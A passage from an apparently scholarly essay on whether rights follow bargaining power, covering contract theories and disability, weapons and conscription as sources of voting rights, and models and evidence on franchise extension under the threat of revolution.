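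A threat gives B little bargaining power if A doubts that he would carry it out. A might doubt a threat to burn a barn, since B could lose his life for it, but a labourer who threatens to stop working only has to stay at home. Economists also disagree about how much an alternative affects the bargain. In models that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky published in 1986, an alternative that A can take only by ending the talks matters only if it is better than what he would have got anyway. If both bargainers are patient, B gets 50 bushels when A can produce 40 alone, and 10 when A can produce 90. On either approach, B gets nothing once A can do without him entirely and has nothing to fear from him.

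### People who can neither contribute nor threaten

Some people are always in B's position in that last case. The philosopher Allen Buchanan discussed them in a 1990 article that Farrelly also excerpts. He uses "justice as reciprocity" for theories on which people have rights only if they can contribute to cooperation or, in Hume's version, harm others. Subject-centred theories, which include status-based views, instead base rights on a person's needs or on capacities other than the power to help or harm others.

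His clearest example is someone so severely disabled from birth that she can never contribute. According to justice as reciprocity, she has no right to even minimal support in a rich society. If the theory covers all moral rights, as Gauthier's does, nobody would violate her rights by using her in pain experiments or to test what bullets do to human tissue.

Gauthier acknowledges that his theory excludes some people. He writes that only those whose abilities are roughly equal or complementary can expect to gain from cooperating, and that people who lower the average level of well-being are not party to the moral relationships his theory supports. In a note, he says the primary problem is care for the handicapped, an issue that "understandably, no one wants to face". He considers the old less of a difficulty because they earned their care by working earlier in life.

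Allen Buchanan has an argument that seems harder to dismiss than our intuitions about such cases, which a defender might call mere sentiment. Whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people organise their work. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be shut out of a society that runs on written contracts, yet be a full member of a group of hunter-gatherers. More capable people may prefer the complicated arrangement because they gain more from it. Their choice helps to determine who counts as a contributor, so we cannot use a theory that gives rights only to contributors to judge whether the choice was fair to the people it excluded. A labourer who was worth 30 bushels before the landowner bought a machine might raise the same complaint.

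In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum extends the objection to most of the contract tradition. She argues that contract theorists confuse who chooses a society's principles with whom the principles are for. Because they imagine the choosers as roughly equal adults seeking mutual advantage, they consider people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals late or not at all. Nussbaum starts instead with a list of capabilities, such as bodily health, play and control over one's environment. She thinks justice requires a society to secure each capability for everyone up to some threshold, as a matter of dignity. This includes the people whom the bargain leaves out, but it doesn't give the strong a self-interested reason to comply. Nussbaum accepts this and relies partly on benevolence.

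### Replies and their costs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* calls cognitive disability a "limit case" for contract theories, because it raises the question of who can be a party to the contract. John Rawls designed his contract to remove bargaining power. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the parties choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position or natural talents. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be the landowner or the labourer lacks the leverage to demand 95 bushels. If the harvest will be 100 bushels however they divide it, Rawls's concern for the worst-off leads to 50 each, whether or not the landowner needs the labourer.

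The drawback is that a self-interested landowner no longer has a reason to keep the agreement, because in real life he knows he is the landowner. Gauthier complains that Rawls never shows that complying is rational for individuals, but Rawls was not trying to show this from self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Gauthier and James Buchanan as Hobbesian contractarians and Rawls as a Kantian contractualist, whose parties are committed to justifying their moral standards publicly.

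The veil of ignorance doesn't include everyone, either. Rawls worked out his theory for a society of normal, fully cooperating members, and his critics object that this leaves out people with severe disabilities. Cai (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice*, argues that the apparent need to exclude them comes from confusing two roles of reciprocity. A distinction of this kind is surely possible, since reciprocity could settle what contributors owe one another without settling whether they owe anything to anyone else. But then the duties to everyone else need some other basis.

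In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The weight of a person's objection to a principle depends on how heavily the principle would burden her, compared with how heavily the alternatives would burden others, and not on her bargaining power. A slave can therefore reasonably reject slavery however firmly his master controls him. A trustee can also object on behalf of someone who cannot reason about principles.

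Scanlon's theory gives the weak real protection, but he cannot derive what is "reasonable" from self-interest. He also has to explain who is owed a justification, and the contract cannot settle this because the answer determines whom it covers. He appeals to the kind of being someone is, which brings his theory close to a status-based view. If reasoning like his or Rawls's ever helped a weak group gain rights, it did so by persuading people, since the group's bargaining power plays no part in the argument.

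*Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis, 2005) explores a contract based on trust, which need not exclude disabled people as a hostile bargain does. This is an attractive way to live together, but a group that can safely ignore others may see no reason to trust them or earn their trust.

Defenders of self-interest can reply that people may want to insure against their own future weakness, since most will at some time be ill, injured or old. Suppose each of ten landowners can produce 100 bushels alone, and each has a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would leave him unable to work or to threaten anyone. Together they can expect nine harvests, or 90 bushels each if they share equally. Many people would prefer a secure 90 to a gamble between 100 and nothing. If they agree to share, a landowner who has an accident has a right that he can no longer enforce, but the others have a reason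 to honour it as long as they may need the scheme themselves. A ruling party that expects to lose an election some day may protect the opposition's rights for the same reason.

Insurance covers only the risks that the people making the bargain still face. A healthy adult cannot become someone who was disabled from birth, and a white planter in Virginia faced no risk of becoming a slave under his own laws. Parents might insure children they have not yet had, but a disabled child's protection would then depend on how much the parents worried about disability. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* similarly argues that attempts to fit severe disability into the contract, where they succeed, make the person's moral status "merely derivative or contingent".

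The protection also weakens as the powerful become more secure. Landowners who could prevent the accident would stop contributing, and a party that expected never to lose an election would have no such reason to protect the opposition.

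## Weapons, military service and political rights

A soldier is useful to the state he serves and could be dangerous to it, so he has two sources of bargaining power, while most people have at most one. Many writers have therefore sought the origin of political rights in war. In their theory, rulers must concede rights to ordinary people when the decisive weapon is cheap and an army needs many people to use it. When the decisive weapon is expensive and a few specialists can win with it, rulers can ignore everyone else.

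### The theory from Aristotle to Orwell

In *Politics*, Aristotle used the theory to explain the history of Greek cities. He writes that the warrior class governed after the kings fell, and that at first this meant the cavalry, because infantry are useless without discipline and nobody yet knew how to train them. As cities grew and the heavy infantry became stronger, more men gained a share in government.

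Aristotle also matched types of force to types of constitution. He expected a strong oligarchy where the land suited cavalry, since only rich men could keep horses, and a second form of oligarchy where it suited heavy infantry. He called light-armed troops and navies "wholly democratic". He said that an oligarchy that recruits light troops from the poor "raises a power against itself", because such troops often beat the rich in civil conflicts. He advised oligarchs to give the people some share in government, but also to train their own sons as light troops so that they would depend less on the poor. Elsewhere he remarks that the poor will fight willingly enough if someone feeds them. He evidently did not believe that rulers always had to give soldiers political rights in return for their service.

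In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed a measure for the theory, the military participation ratio, which is the share of a population that a state uses in war. A country of ten million people with 50,000 professional soldiers has a ratio of 0.5 per cent, and if it drafts a million men the ratio is 10 per cent. Andreski argued that a high ratio tends to reduce inequality, because rulers who need much of the population to fight also need its goodwill. He thought cheap rifles were the technical condition for mass conscription, as Hariri and Wingender (2025) note in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*. The Soviet Union is a difficult case for his argument. It had more than ten million people under arms at once during the Second World War, but they gained no real say in government, perhaps because a state willing to shoot deserters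 may not need much goodwill.

*Suffrage (voting right) and the widespread availability of cheap and easy-to-use firearms* (Sachdeva, 2023) quotes a passage of *Tragedy and Hope* in which the American historian Carroll Quigley contrasts "amateur" weapons, which are cheap and need little training, with "specialist" weapons such as the armoured knight's horse and lance. He argues that a minority with specialist weapons can usually force the majority to obey, but that where amateur weapons dominate, men are roughly equal in military power, so a majority can make a minority yield.

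George Orwell had drawn a similar contrast in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, where he called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. A simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", he wrote, as long as there is no answer to it. He was most concerned with who could make or obtain a weapon. Workshops almost anywhere could produce a musket, and smugglers could supply rifles to people without any industry, which he thought explained why Boers and Moroccans could fight for their independence. The atomic bomb needed an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage, and he feared it would leave oppressed people unable to revolt.

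In Andreski's account, rulers need people to fight for them, while in Orwell's, rulers cannot overpower people who have their own weapons. Either condition can exist without the other. A government can draft a million men and lock up their rifles when they go home, and settlers on a frontier may all own guns although no government needs them as soldiers.

### The long gap between guns and votes

Firearms were winning European battles by about 1500. At Cerignola in 1503, Spanish troops with arquebuses, an early type of long gun, helped defeat French cavalry and Swiss pikemen. In 1848, France became the first large European state to give nearly all men the vote permanently. If guns led to voting rights, the delay of more than three centuries needs an explanation.

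Quigley attributes the delay to guns remaining expensive and difficult to use until about 1800. By 1840 a Colt revolver cost $27 and a Springfield musket not much more, and these were about as good as any weapon a person could buy. But Hariri and Wingender write in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that the early musket required little training and worked best in volleys, so rulers who wanted to win needed large armies. If they are right, difficulty of use can't explain the delay. The high price of guns might, but prices from 1840 alone don't show when guns became cheap. Cheaper guns also help governments, which buy them by the thousand and have soldiers to use them.

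John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth offer a better answer in *Forged through Fire* (2016), where they argue that the size of armies mattered more than the gun. In their account, gunpowder favoured infantry over knights but did not by itself force monarchs to share power with commoners. Kings could hire soldiers, so they bargained with the people who had the money to fund them. Hariri and Wingender likewise describe early modern rulers granting legal rights to their creditors and representation to taxpayers. According to Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, commoners gained leverage when wars required more men than any ruler could afford to hire.

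*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that armies became so large mainly because of the railway. Before railways, soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but carts had to bring their supplies. Armies that lived off the land instead had to keep moving or starve, and an army of a million would have starved quickly. Trains could feed and move such an army, and the telegraph allowed generals to command it. States could then put as much as 10 per cent of their population in uniform. Paying so many men a market wage would have required ruinous taxes, so governments had a strong reason to conscript them.

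To test this, the three political scientists collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They looked for a change after each of three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when France first used railways in a major way in war; and 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. Army size and the share of the population in the army both rose significantly after 1859 and fell after 1970. Neither rose significantly after 1789, which counts against the common view that revolutionary nationalism created the mass army. When they accounted for the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles, the dates no longer had a significant effect, and countries with more track mobilised more people.

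Governments might have built more railways because they wanted large armies, which would reverse the direction of causation. Onorato and colleagues present evidence that governments expecting war took control of railways and influenced their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out the same problem with missiles.

Railways shorten the gap but do not close it. They could help to explain why Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, but they come too late to explain France in 1848 or the American states that had enfranchised most white men before the Civil War. Rights may also have produced soldiers, since someone who has gained a farm or a vote has something to fight for. Onorato and colleagues mention that the French armies of the 1790s fought after the abolition of noble privileges, and that the Chinese communists of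 the 1940s recruited after taking land from landlords. A ruler who grants rights for this effect is still conceding them to people whose help he needs, but the concession comes before the large army, so it may be easy to mistake for generosity.

### Guns on the goldfields and in the slave trade

Most studies of weapons and rights concern states that already had armies and laws. The economist John Umbeck chose California after the discovery of gold in 1848 because it had neither. In *Might Makes Rights* (1981), he assumes, much as in James Buchanan's natural distribution, that nobody will accept a share worth less than he could take by force. Nearly every miner had a gun, so Umbeck treated them as roughly equal in strength and expected them to agree on claims of roughly equal value, with smaller plots where the ground was richer. He found that the rules of the mining camps fitted this pattern.

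Later historians doubt that those rules gave miners much security. McDowell (2024), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, describes the claims of 1848 and 1849 as little more than rights of use. She agrees that miners were remarkably law-abiding, but says that the men who "jumped" claims were following strict rules, as were the men who held them. Clay and Wright, in *Order Without Law?*, find that the camps' codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of claim-holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation. They explain this by the race for a few very rich deposits, in which a miner who held one claim might soon jump another.

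Umbeck's theory is based on equal strength, so it should predict that claim-jumpers would get terms too, since they also had guns. A more serious difficulty is that almost everyone in the camps was armed, which leaves no unarmed camp for comparison. The miners might have agreed on equal claims anyway, perhaps because equal shares are the easiest rule for strangers to accept. The miners were much less generous to outsiders. California imposed a heavy tax on foreign miners in 1850, and armed settlers killed thousands of Native Californians. Cheap guns helped the miners deal with one another as equals, but also helped them drive other people off the land.

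The Atlantic slave trade fits the theory much less well. West Africa imported large quantities of muskets and gunpowder in the eighteenth century, and by Orwell's test the musket was a democratic weapon. Yet raiders used guns to capture people and sold the captives for more guns. In *The Gun-Slave Hypothesis and the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (2018), the economic historian Warren Whatley compared British gunpowder exports to Africa with the number of people British ships carried away as slaves. He found that unusually large gunpowder imports led to more slave exports, which then attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years.

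Orwell's condition that there must be no answer to the weapon only partly explains this case. Villagers with muskets could have resisted raiders with muskets, but the raiders and the rulers who dealt with European merchants got the guns first and had captives to trade for more. Even a cheap weapon can increase inequality if one group controls the supply.

### Payment for service and fear of soldiers

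A government that drafts many men who cannot vote and then gives them the vote may be rewarding their service, or it may fear that they will turn their rifles against it. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tried to distinguish between these explanations using data on conscription and the franchise since the Napoleonic Wars.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about timing. If the vote is a reward for military service, governments should grant it during a war, when they are asking men to risk their lives. If governments grant it out of fear, they should do so just after the war. Soldiers at the front can't easily turn on their own government because they would then have to face the foreign enemy without its support, but an army returning home, whether victorious or beaten, no longer has this constraint. The explanations also lead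 to different predictions about which reforms governments will make. A reward can consist of a vote for the men who serve. A frightened government, the argument goes, would have to make broader reforms, such as introducing elections or ending the monarch's control over ministers.

The study covers 1,371 country-years, each being one country observed for one year. It leaves out countries that had already given all men the vote, at least on paper. Governments extended the vote to more men on economic grounds 47 times, or in about 3 per cent of the country-years, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985.

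Conscription alone made no significant difference. Once they included war, and controlled for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and revenue from oil and minerals, Ingesson and colleagues obtained these predicted chances of an extension in any one year:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

The figure for a conscript army at war differs significantly from the other three, which do not differ significantly from one another. If the yearly chances stayed constant through a four-year war, a country with conscripts would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote, compared with about 6 per cent for a country without them.

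There was no reliable link between conscription and votes for women, whom almost no state in the data conscripted. This is the expected result if states gave conscripts the vote in return for their service, and it makes a general wave of reform a less likely explanation for the result for men. Conscription did not make a transition to democracy more likely, even just after a war, and it did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

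Ingesson and colleagues conclude that reward for military service explains the pattern better than fear does. The wartime result seems robust. They measured war a year before the outcome, so the main estimate also counts votes granted in the year after a war ended. But the result held when they measured war in the same year and when they controlled for wars that had just ended. It also held when they compared each country only with itself over time.

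The pattern less clearly rules out fear as a motive, because a government can foresee demobilisation. Britain passed its Representation of the People Act in February 1918, nine months before the armistice and less than a year after mutinous Russian soldiers had helped to bring down the tsar. A frightened government might also offer the smallest concession that could work, and giving men the vote concedes less than handing over control of ministers. Germany, which Ingesson and colleagues use as an example, fits neither explanation neatly. Bismarck extended the vote to all men when he unified the country in 1871, after the war with France, but he had already done the same in the North German Confederation in 1867. Prussia, the largest German state, conscripted its men but until 1918 kept a voting system for its own parliament that gave the rich far more weight.

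The negative result on democracy is a problem for any optimistic reading. Only three transitions to democracy in the countries with franchise data occurred in the same year as an extension of the vote. The legal right to vote is worth much less if the elected assembly cannot remove the government, so wartime governments may often have rewarded their soldiers with a vote that gave them little power. Ingesson and colleagues also point to other forms of compensation, including pensions for veterans of the American Civil War, education and other benefits for American veterans after 1945, and the high taxes on the rich that accompanied both world wars.

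"Payment" can mean two things. Soldiers may have bargaining power, because unwilling ones desert, hide from the draft or fight badly, and the state may grant the vote to make them willing. But voters and ministers may also think it unfair to send a man to die for a state in which he has no say, in which case the explanation includes a belief about justice. Ingesson and colleagues combine the two when they describe a desire to overcome the "perceived injustice" of conscripting men without political rights. An anonymous Athenian of the fifth century BC, the earliest known author to connect military service with political rights, also combined them. He disliked democracy but thought it just that the poor had more power than the rich in Athens, because the poor rowed the ships that made the city strong.

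The data do not show whether governments extend rights out of need or fairness, but some cases help. If need is the reason, governments should give rights to people whose cooperation they still require and neglect those whose service is over or whom they can compel. Canada in 1917 seems to fit the need explanation. The government wanted conscripts but lacked popular support for the draft, so it gave the vote to everyone serving in the forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21. A second law the same year gave the vote to soldiers' female relatives and took it from conscientious objectors and many immigrants from enemy countries. Through these laws, the governing party chose voters who would support its policy. Many Black American soldiers came home from both world wars to states that still kept them from voting, which shows how little a government may concede for service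 it can get anyway.

The political scientist David L. Rousseau finds in *War and Rights* that war also reduces citizens' rights in the short term, but that rights expand as a war becomes longer and larger. His statistics cover Europe from 1900 to 1950 and the world from 1893 to 2011. The pattern fits the idea that governments grant rights when they need people's help, since a government can begin a war with the soldiers and money it has but must later ask for more. A short war may therefore leave people with fewer rights and nothing in return.

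Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016), in *Democracy and International Conflict*, argue that a rich elite may extend the vote to commit itself to higher military spending, rather than as a reward or out of fear. In their model, a tax takes the same percentage of everyone's income, while everyone benefits equally from the territory the army wins or holds. Poorer voters pay less for the same benefit, so they want a bigger army. Once poorer people can vote, foreign rivals know that the country will spend heavily, and some may cut back because they can't expect to keep up.

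In the model, the elite gains from the new voters' preferences and has nothing to fear from them, so the new voters' power would play no part in the explanation. In the version with two countries, though, only the side that is already stronger has a reason to widen the franchise, and the weaker side would do better to narrow it. Vesperoni and Wärneryd support the theory with the timing of British reform and imperial expansion, and with Disraeli's remark in 1872 that the working classes were proud of belonging to an imperial country. The remark shows that Disraeli hoped new voters would support the empire, but not that he wanted them to commit Parliament to a larger military budget. The theory also assumes that a labourer and a landowner gained equally from conquered land, which is hard to believe.

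### French veterans of the American war

Military service can also change what soldiers want and teach them how to get it. *Revolutionary Contagion* (Jha and Wilkinson 2016) opens with the attack on the Bastille in July 1789, which had stalled by mid-afternoon because the crowd had no artillery. Two army veterans had cannon brought in and positioned, and the governor surrendered after six shots. Several of the leading attackers had fought in the American Revolution.

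A shortage of ships allowed a better test than a few striking biographies could. In 1780 France assigned 7,683 men to an expedition to America under the Comte de Rochambeau, but it had ships for only 5,028. The Neustrie and Anhalt regiments were among those left behind, and a British blockade later stopped them from following. Jha and Wilkinson compared the home districts of the soldiers who went with those of the soldiers who were left behind. Districts with more of Rochambeau's men had not been more likely to riot between 1776 and 1788, and they did not have more schools or buy more Enlightenment books.

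In 1789 the king asked each district for a list of its grievances. A district with 10 per cent more Rochambeau veterans was 0.58 percentage points more likely to send a list that a historian later classed among the most strongly democratic, compared with an average likelihood of 9.45 per cent. Districts with more of these veterans also founded political clubs earlier. The soldiers left in France had no comparable effect on the lists. Districts with more veterans of either kind were more likely to have a revolt or riot in 1789, with no significant difference between the two groups.

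Jha and Wilkinson infer that soldiers learned to organise wherever they served, and that those who went to America also brought home democratic ideas. Both groups knew how to use the same muskets, so skill with weapons does not explain the difference between them. Enlightenment books had little effect on these outcomes in districts without American veterans, so the influence of ideas seems to have depended on organisers. This result supports only part of the causal claim. The veterans' skills gave their neighbours organisational power, but what people demanded depended on their beliefs. The estimated effects are also fairly small, and they concern demands and unrest rather than rights obtained.

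### Arms that need fewer soldiers

If cheap weapons and mass armies helped people to gain rights, weapons that need fewer soldiers should make rights harder to gain. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tested this with data on 29 arms technologies, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone, in all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. They gave a country one point for each technology it used or had replaced with a better one of the same type. They found that, among autocracies with the same income per person, those that scored above the median were about half as likely to become democracies as those that scored below it.

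They think the reason is repression. Mass resistance made democratisation significantly more likely, but only in countries whose weapons were not ahead of their economic development. In western Europe, guns and factories developed together, so people gained the means to demand rights at about the same time as governments gained better means to suppress them. Elsewhere, rulers could import modern arms long before their countries had a large middle class. Their JOP Blog post, *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, summarises a second study and reports that this imbalance also led to more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies.

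This fits Orwell's conclusion but not quite his reason, which was a worry that rebels could not afford or build the new weapons. Hariri and Wingender add that although a tank costs far more than a musket, it does more damage per pound spent and per soldier. A government can therefore use tanks to control a crowd cheaply, even though the crowd would find them expensive to acquire.

A simple comparison could be misleading, because an autocrat who expects a revolt may buy weapons for that reason. The weapons would then go with unrest, and the comparison would not show their own effect. Hariri and Wingender therefore predict each country's arms from the arms of other countries, giving more weight to those nearby. If a country's neighbours adopt machine guns, it will probably adopt them soon afterwards, whatever its own people are doing. They use only this predicted part of the variation to estimate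 the effect on democracy. (Economists call such a predictor an instrument.)

The method relies on the strong assumption that neighbours' weapons affect a country's chance of democracy only through that country's own weapons. Well-armed neighbours may also be richer, trade more or start wars, any of which could affect democracy directly. Hariri and Wingender reported that their predictor was not correlated with income, trade, wars or military disputes.

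Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis with the original data and code. They first gave recently adopted technologies more weight than old ones. The estimates stayed about the same size, though some became less significant and the predictor became somewhat weaker. They then left out one country, one decade or one region at a time, and no single omission changed the main result.

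In a last, less reassuring test, Sen and colleagues shuffled the predictor at random 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce links as strong as the real ones. It never did for trade or military disputes, but it did once for income and 21 times for war. This suggests that the predictor is related to all four, which the original check was supposed to rule out. Sen and colleagues say only that it is "somewhat less clear" whether the check holds. They shuffled the finished predictor instead of rebuilding it each time, because 1,000 rebuilds would have taken about ten days. Shuffling it this way breaks up the natural similarity between neighbouring countries and years, so it could make coincidences look significant. The link between arms and lasting autocracy is well supported, but the evidence that arms cause autocracy to last is weaker than the original article suggests.

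Even if the estimate is right, it concerns only probabilities, and many well-armed autocracies have fallen. In Portugal in 1974 the army overthrew the dictatorship, and in East Germany in 1989 the security forces did not fire on the crowds in Leipzig. A count of weapons does not measure whether people will agree to use them. Until armed drones and other automated forces can replace most soldiers, a government's power over its people depends partly on persuading some of them to obey.

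## The threat of revolution and the right to vote

During the nineteenth century, most western European governments gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax the existing voters. A government that feared revolution could usually have used troops or offered smaller concessions, such as poor relief. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich extended the vote to prevent revolution, and that smaller concessions might have failed because the poor would not have believed any promise that left the rich in power.

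### Why the poor might refuse a promise of money

In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. Everyone owns some capital, which stands for land, skills and equipment, and earns an income from it. The government can tax all incomes at a single rate and pay everyone an equal share of the proceeds, so any tax moves money from rich to poor. The tax rate has a ceiling because people can also use their capital at home, where it earns less but the government can't tax it. If the rate rises too far, everyone does this and the government collects no revenue.

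A revolution is worthwhile only in some years. In a dangerous year, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war, a revolution would destroy part of the capital and the poor would seize the rest. In a quiet year, it would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. Every year has the same chance, q, of being dangerous, whatever happened the year before.

In a year when revolution is a threat, the rich act before the poor do. They can do nothing, tax themselves for the benefit of the poor, or extend the vote. They would lose everything in a revolution, so they will make a concession if one can prevent it. They prefer the tax to sharing power because they can end it as soon as the threat passes. The poor know this, so if such years are rare, they can expect little from the tax and may do better to revolt while they can. If they get the vote, they become the majority of voters and can set the tax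 rate in quiet years as well.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the people are poor, each with capital of 0.25, while each rich person has 4, so the average is 1. Capital earns its own value every year in the taxed economy and 60 per cent of that at home, which limits the tax rate to 40 per cent. People value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so a steady income of 1 a year is worth 10 in total. A revolution preserves 32 per cent of the capital. (The paper requires the poor to have capital of at least 1. Multiplying everyone's capital by four satisfies this without changing any of the comparisons.)

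If nothing changes, a poor person earns 0.25 a year, worth 2.5 in total. After a revolution, the poor, who are 80 per cent of the population, share 0.32, so each gets 0.4 a year, worth 4.0 in total. In a democracy, a poor person keeps 0.15 after tax and receives a payment of 0.4, for an income of 0.55 a year, worth 5.5 in total.

Without the vote, the most that the rich can offer is the same 0.55 in dangerous years and the usual 0.25 in quiet ones. Each quiet year therefore costs the poor person 0.3 compared with democracy. All future years together count for nine times as much as the present one, and each has a chance of 1 − q of being quiet:

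Value of the best transfers without the vote = 5.5 − 2.7(1 − q)

| Chance that a year is dangerous (q) | Best transfers | Revolution | Are transfers enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.07 | 4.0 | No |
| 0.3 | 3.61 | 4.0 | No |
| 0.6 | 4.42 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 5.23 | 4.0 | Yes |

Transfers alone are enough only if q is above about 0.44. In the model, the poor get the vote when they are a threat only occasionally. If the threat is constant, they get welfare payments instead, because they can rely on the rich having to keep paying. This is surprising, since one would expect the most dangerous poor to be the most likely to get the vote.

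The model also implies that a fairly equal society may extend the vote late or never. If each poor person had capital of 0.5 instead of 0.25, an ordinary income would be worth 5.0 and a revolution only 4.0, so nobody would want a revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later issued a correction under the same title. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), it concerns the proposition that contains the threshold for q. The example above shows a gap in that proposition. Below the threshold, the rich are supposed to extend the vote in the first dangerous year because the poor would otherwise revolt. But if the poor were sure of getting the vote in the next dangerous year, they might prefer to wait. When q is 0.3, accepting the transfers and waiting is worth about 5.0 to them, more than revolution. The rich could then safely refuse to extend the vote, and they would have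 the same reason to refuse next time, so the poor should not have been sure of getting it.

Closing the gap changes the result. In the example, the rich are certain to extend the vote only if q is below about 0.07. Between 0.07 and 0.44, they extend it in some dangerous years and only pay the poor in others, and the poor sometimes revolt when refused the vote. The chance that the rich extend the vote in a dangerous year is about 69 per cent when q is 0.1 and 10 per cent when q is 0.3. A more frequent threat still makes the vote less likely in any given crisis, but the change is gradual, and a revolution can happen even though both sides behave sensibly.

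### Germany, France and the value of a vote

Acemoglu and Robinson apply their result to Germany, which in the late nineteenth century had a strong labour movement and the largest socialist party in Europe. Britain and France had weaker labour movements, yet they extended the vote while Germany built a welfare state. If German workers posed a constant threat of revolution, they could trust the elite to keep paying for welfare.

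But all German men could already vote for the national parliament in 1871, twelve years before Bismarck's first social insurance law. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that landlords controlled rural voting and that the parliament could not appoint ministers. That is true, but it means that Germany's rulers withheld control of the government rather than the vote, so Germany fits the model only if the vote brings such control.

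The model also assumes that the rich can't take the vote back. If they could, giving people the vote would be no more credible than promising them money. In France, crowds in Paris pushed reluctant republican leaders into accepting the vote for all men in 1848, but a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million men. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte restored it after his coup of December 1851, but he then used plebiscites to confirm his own rule, and voters had little control over him.

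Voting may nevertheless make people harder to exclude later. Before 1848, only about 200,000 French men could vote in national elections, while about 2.7 million could elect local councils. The law on local elections let a larger share of residents vote in some communes than in others, for reasons that had little to do with the communes' politics. Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas (2024), in *Peasants into Citizens*, found that communes where a larger share could vote later subscribed to more newspapers, resisted the coup of 1851 more strongly and opposed Bonaparte more in the plebiscites. If voting helps people organise, a group's power is partly a result of the rights it already has, which complicates any attempt to explain rights by power. The elite would also have a reason to resist even a small extension of the vote.

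Reform can also increase unrest. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, studied disturbances among Russian peasants by comparing groups that gained reforms at different times. Unrest among former serfs increased after the emancipation of 1861, which the tsar had hoped would prevent it. Peasants had to pay for land that many thought was already theirs, and local nobles had a large part in carrying out the reform. This does not refute the model, which says that a concession must be worth more to the poor than revolution, but it shows that a government can badly misjudge what will satisfy people.

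### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Local riots are an imperfect measure of the fear of revolution, since whatever caused them may also have caused the reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2014) therefore looks at revolutions in other countries, which could encourage local radicals and alarm local rulers.

"Workers of the World, Unite! Franchise Extensions and the Threat of Revolution in Europe ..." records 42 revolutionary events in Europe over that period. An event counted if, for a month or more, at least two armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of a state. The main results use the 16 largest events, and some versions give more weight to events in countries that were nearby or had a related language. The paper compares these events with the share of men who could vote in 12 western European countries, and with the dates of reforms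 in a wider sample.

One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a reform by 75 per cent, so that odds of 4 to 100 would become 7 to 100. These estimates take account of income, schooling, urbanisation and war, among other things. The order of events is also usually consistent with the threat of revolution leading to reform. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king promised reform to a crowd in Copenhagen as revolution spread across central Europe.

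Aidt and Jensen also add repression to the original model. The elite extends the vote only if repression would cost more than everything it expects to lose under democracy. In the numerical example, democracy cuts a rich person's income from 4 a year to 2.8. The total loss is worth 12, or three years of his original income, so he would prefer repression if it cost him less than that. Cheap and effective weapons make repression more likely.

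A foreign revolution can spread ideas as well as fear, so Aidt and Jensen counted the liberal and radical writers each country had, at home and abroad. Including these writers did not weaken the link between foreign revolutions and reform. Reforms abroad had no clear effect on the share of men who could vote, but a country was more likely to pass a reform when others were doing so. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of foreign revolutions on the timing of reforms, although the effect remained statistically significant. Countries may therefore have been partly imitating each other. But Aidt and Jensen's theory predicts the same pattern, because rulers see a reform abroad as a sign that they are in danger.

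The evidence is weaker at ruling out shocks that affected all of Europe in the same year, which can account for 98 per cent of the variation in the simple count of foreign revolutions. Aidt and Jensen therefore have to rely on some countries being closer to a revolution than others. The link between foreign revolutions and voting reform persists, but the estimate is less precise. News, exiles and pamphlets also reach nearby countries first, so distance cannot fully separate the effect of fear from that of persuasion.

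Sweden offers a cleaner comparison over time. In 1917, according to Acemoglu and Robinson, a Conservative-majority chamber rejected a government proposal for full male suffrage. In November 1918, after revolution in Germany and mass protests by Swedish workers, the Conservatives dropped their opposition. They had heard the arguments for equal votes for decades, and probably few of them were persuaded within that one year.

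### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The best local evidence comes from the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines and burned property between August 1830 and the spring of 1831. Aidt and Franck counted the riots near each of 244 constituencies, from a total of 2,818. Most of the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform, with the Whigs and Radicals in favour and nearly all Tories against, so the seats each side won show how far local support had shifted.

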